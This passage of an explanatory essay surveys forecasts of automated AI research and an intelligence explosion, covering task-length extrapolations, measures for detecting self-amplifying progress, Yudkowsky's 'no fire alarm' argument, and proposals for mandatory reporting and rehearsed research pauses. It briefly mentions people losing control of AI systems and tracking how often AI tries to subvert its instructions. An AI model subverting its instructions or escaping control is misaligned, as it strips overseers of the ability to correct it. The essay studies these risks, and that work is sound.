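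Forecasters have often tried to date that starting point from the length of the tasks AI can complete. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that early in 2026, the best model had an 80% chance of success at tasks that take an expert about 1 hour and 10 minutes. If an Automated Coder has to manage tasks that take one working year, about 2,000 hours, it is almost 11 doublings away. At four months per doubling, it would arrive in late 2029. If it has to manage three-year tasks and each doubling takes five and a half months, as Kokotajlo used to assume, it would arrive in late 2031. But if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it would arrive in mid-2028.

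All three calculations fit the same starting point. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that people disagree strongly about how much the doublings should speed up, which can lead to "vastly different predictions". They also doubt whether any finite task length corresponds to an Automated Coder. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, but much of the evidence for this speedup comes from the engineers' own estimates, which are unreliable.

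Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even the starting point is misleading, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. OpenAI's internal records show that the length of real tasks AI completes reliably grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. This is a good argument against using the benchmark trend to predict dates. But four months is a short period, and people may give AI longer or messier tasks as it improves.

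### What would follow

Vinge thought nobody could see past the arrival of superhuman minds, and one researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues still spoke of an event horizon. But some broad consequences are easier to predict than the date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

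Chan, Winter and colleagues expect this progress to be uneven. In computer security, attack and defence might both speed up, since both are mostly digital. In biology, AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and deliver each dose of vaccine. They also worry that people could lose control of AI systems, and that whoever had the best ones could escape the usual checks on power. They concede that scientific experiments, supply chains and regulation might keep even superhuman AI from changing the world quickly. The prediction that physical defences would lag depends on familiar facts about factories and clinics, so it is more reliable than any estimate of how much new technology AI would produce.

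Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very many people or overthrows the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). This is striking because he had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Most people in AI safety still think risks this extreme are years away. Six months without such a disaster wouldn't prove Christiano wrong, since he only said there was a chance, but it would be some evidence that the chance wasn't high.

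### Whether people would notice

In Burtsev's model, AI progress can begin to amplify itself without anyone being able to tell. If R is 1.1, each improvement leads to only slightly more than one further improvement. With Burtsev's slow baseline, a small lead over expected progress would then take about 87 years to double, or about 12 years if research ran ten times as fast. Rapid progress isn't a reliable sign, because a company can get it by buying more chips while R stays below 1. Watching one company may not be enough, because if companies learn quickly from each other, R can exceed 1 for the industry while it is below 1 for every company.

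Burtsev therefore recommends measuring the parts of R directly. The most useful evidence would be whether each gain in AI's research ability contributes more to the next gain than the previous one did. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures, several of which would help. Companies could record how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to computing power rather than people, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and how often it tries to subvert its instructions. No single measure is enough, because an increase in AI decisions might be harmless if the work were good but alarming if defects were also rising. Companies could report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence.

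Other warning signs would change forecasts less than one might expect. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Even then, the median expert put the chance of progress becoming three times as fast at only 20.5%, and the median superforecaster at 18%. Better-than-human scores on day-long research tasks would have changed their forecasts little, because many already expected such scores by 2027.

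Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign would convince people in general that AGI was near. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects no equivalent signal for AI, because people will be able to dismiss each advance as unimportant until it is too late.

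He adds that even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. In 1939, Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before his own reactor sustained one. These mistakes show that expert confidence isn't a safe substitute for an alarm, though two examples can't establish how often insiders are wrong.

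The events of 2026 partly support Yudkowsky. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster around October 2025, but the following year Todd still found it "too early to tell" in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* METR's estimate became public only in November 2026, about thirteen months after the change. Anthropic had even set a kind of warning threshold. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company had promised to have strict security and monitoring in place by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic said it hadn't reached that threshold. METR's estimate for October was almost exactly at the threshold, with a range wide enough to support either side.

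However, METR's report changed many minds within days, which is more than Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. A measurement from a trusted outsider may be the closest thing to a fire alarm for AI that we will get.

Outsiders can only measure what companies let them see. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Their reasons included keeping a lead over competitors and saving scarce chips for research. METR's evidence included three unreleased models better than any the public had seen. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that since October, Anthropic has given six METR employees much the same access as its own risk assessors, and that they can publish without its approval, subject to limited redactions.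 This is an improvement, but it covers only one company, which can withdraw the access.

Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to require such reporting. Their September 2026 paper is a warning by some of the best-known people in AI, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Some work for the companies that are automating AI research, so they have better information than most outsiders but also a stake in the result. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports them as saying that self-improving AI *will* cause an intelligence explosion, but they wrote only that it *could*.

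They argue for acting early, whatever the date of an explosion, because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build, while an explosion might compress years of AI progress into months. If governments wait until everyone agrees that it has started, they write, "the window for action may close". They recommend working out in advance how to pause particular research in data centres, and rehearsing the decisions with war games. They also admit that a government could abuse the power to pause research by holding back every company except the one it favoured.
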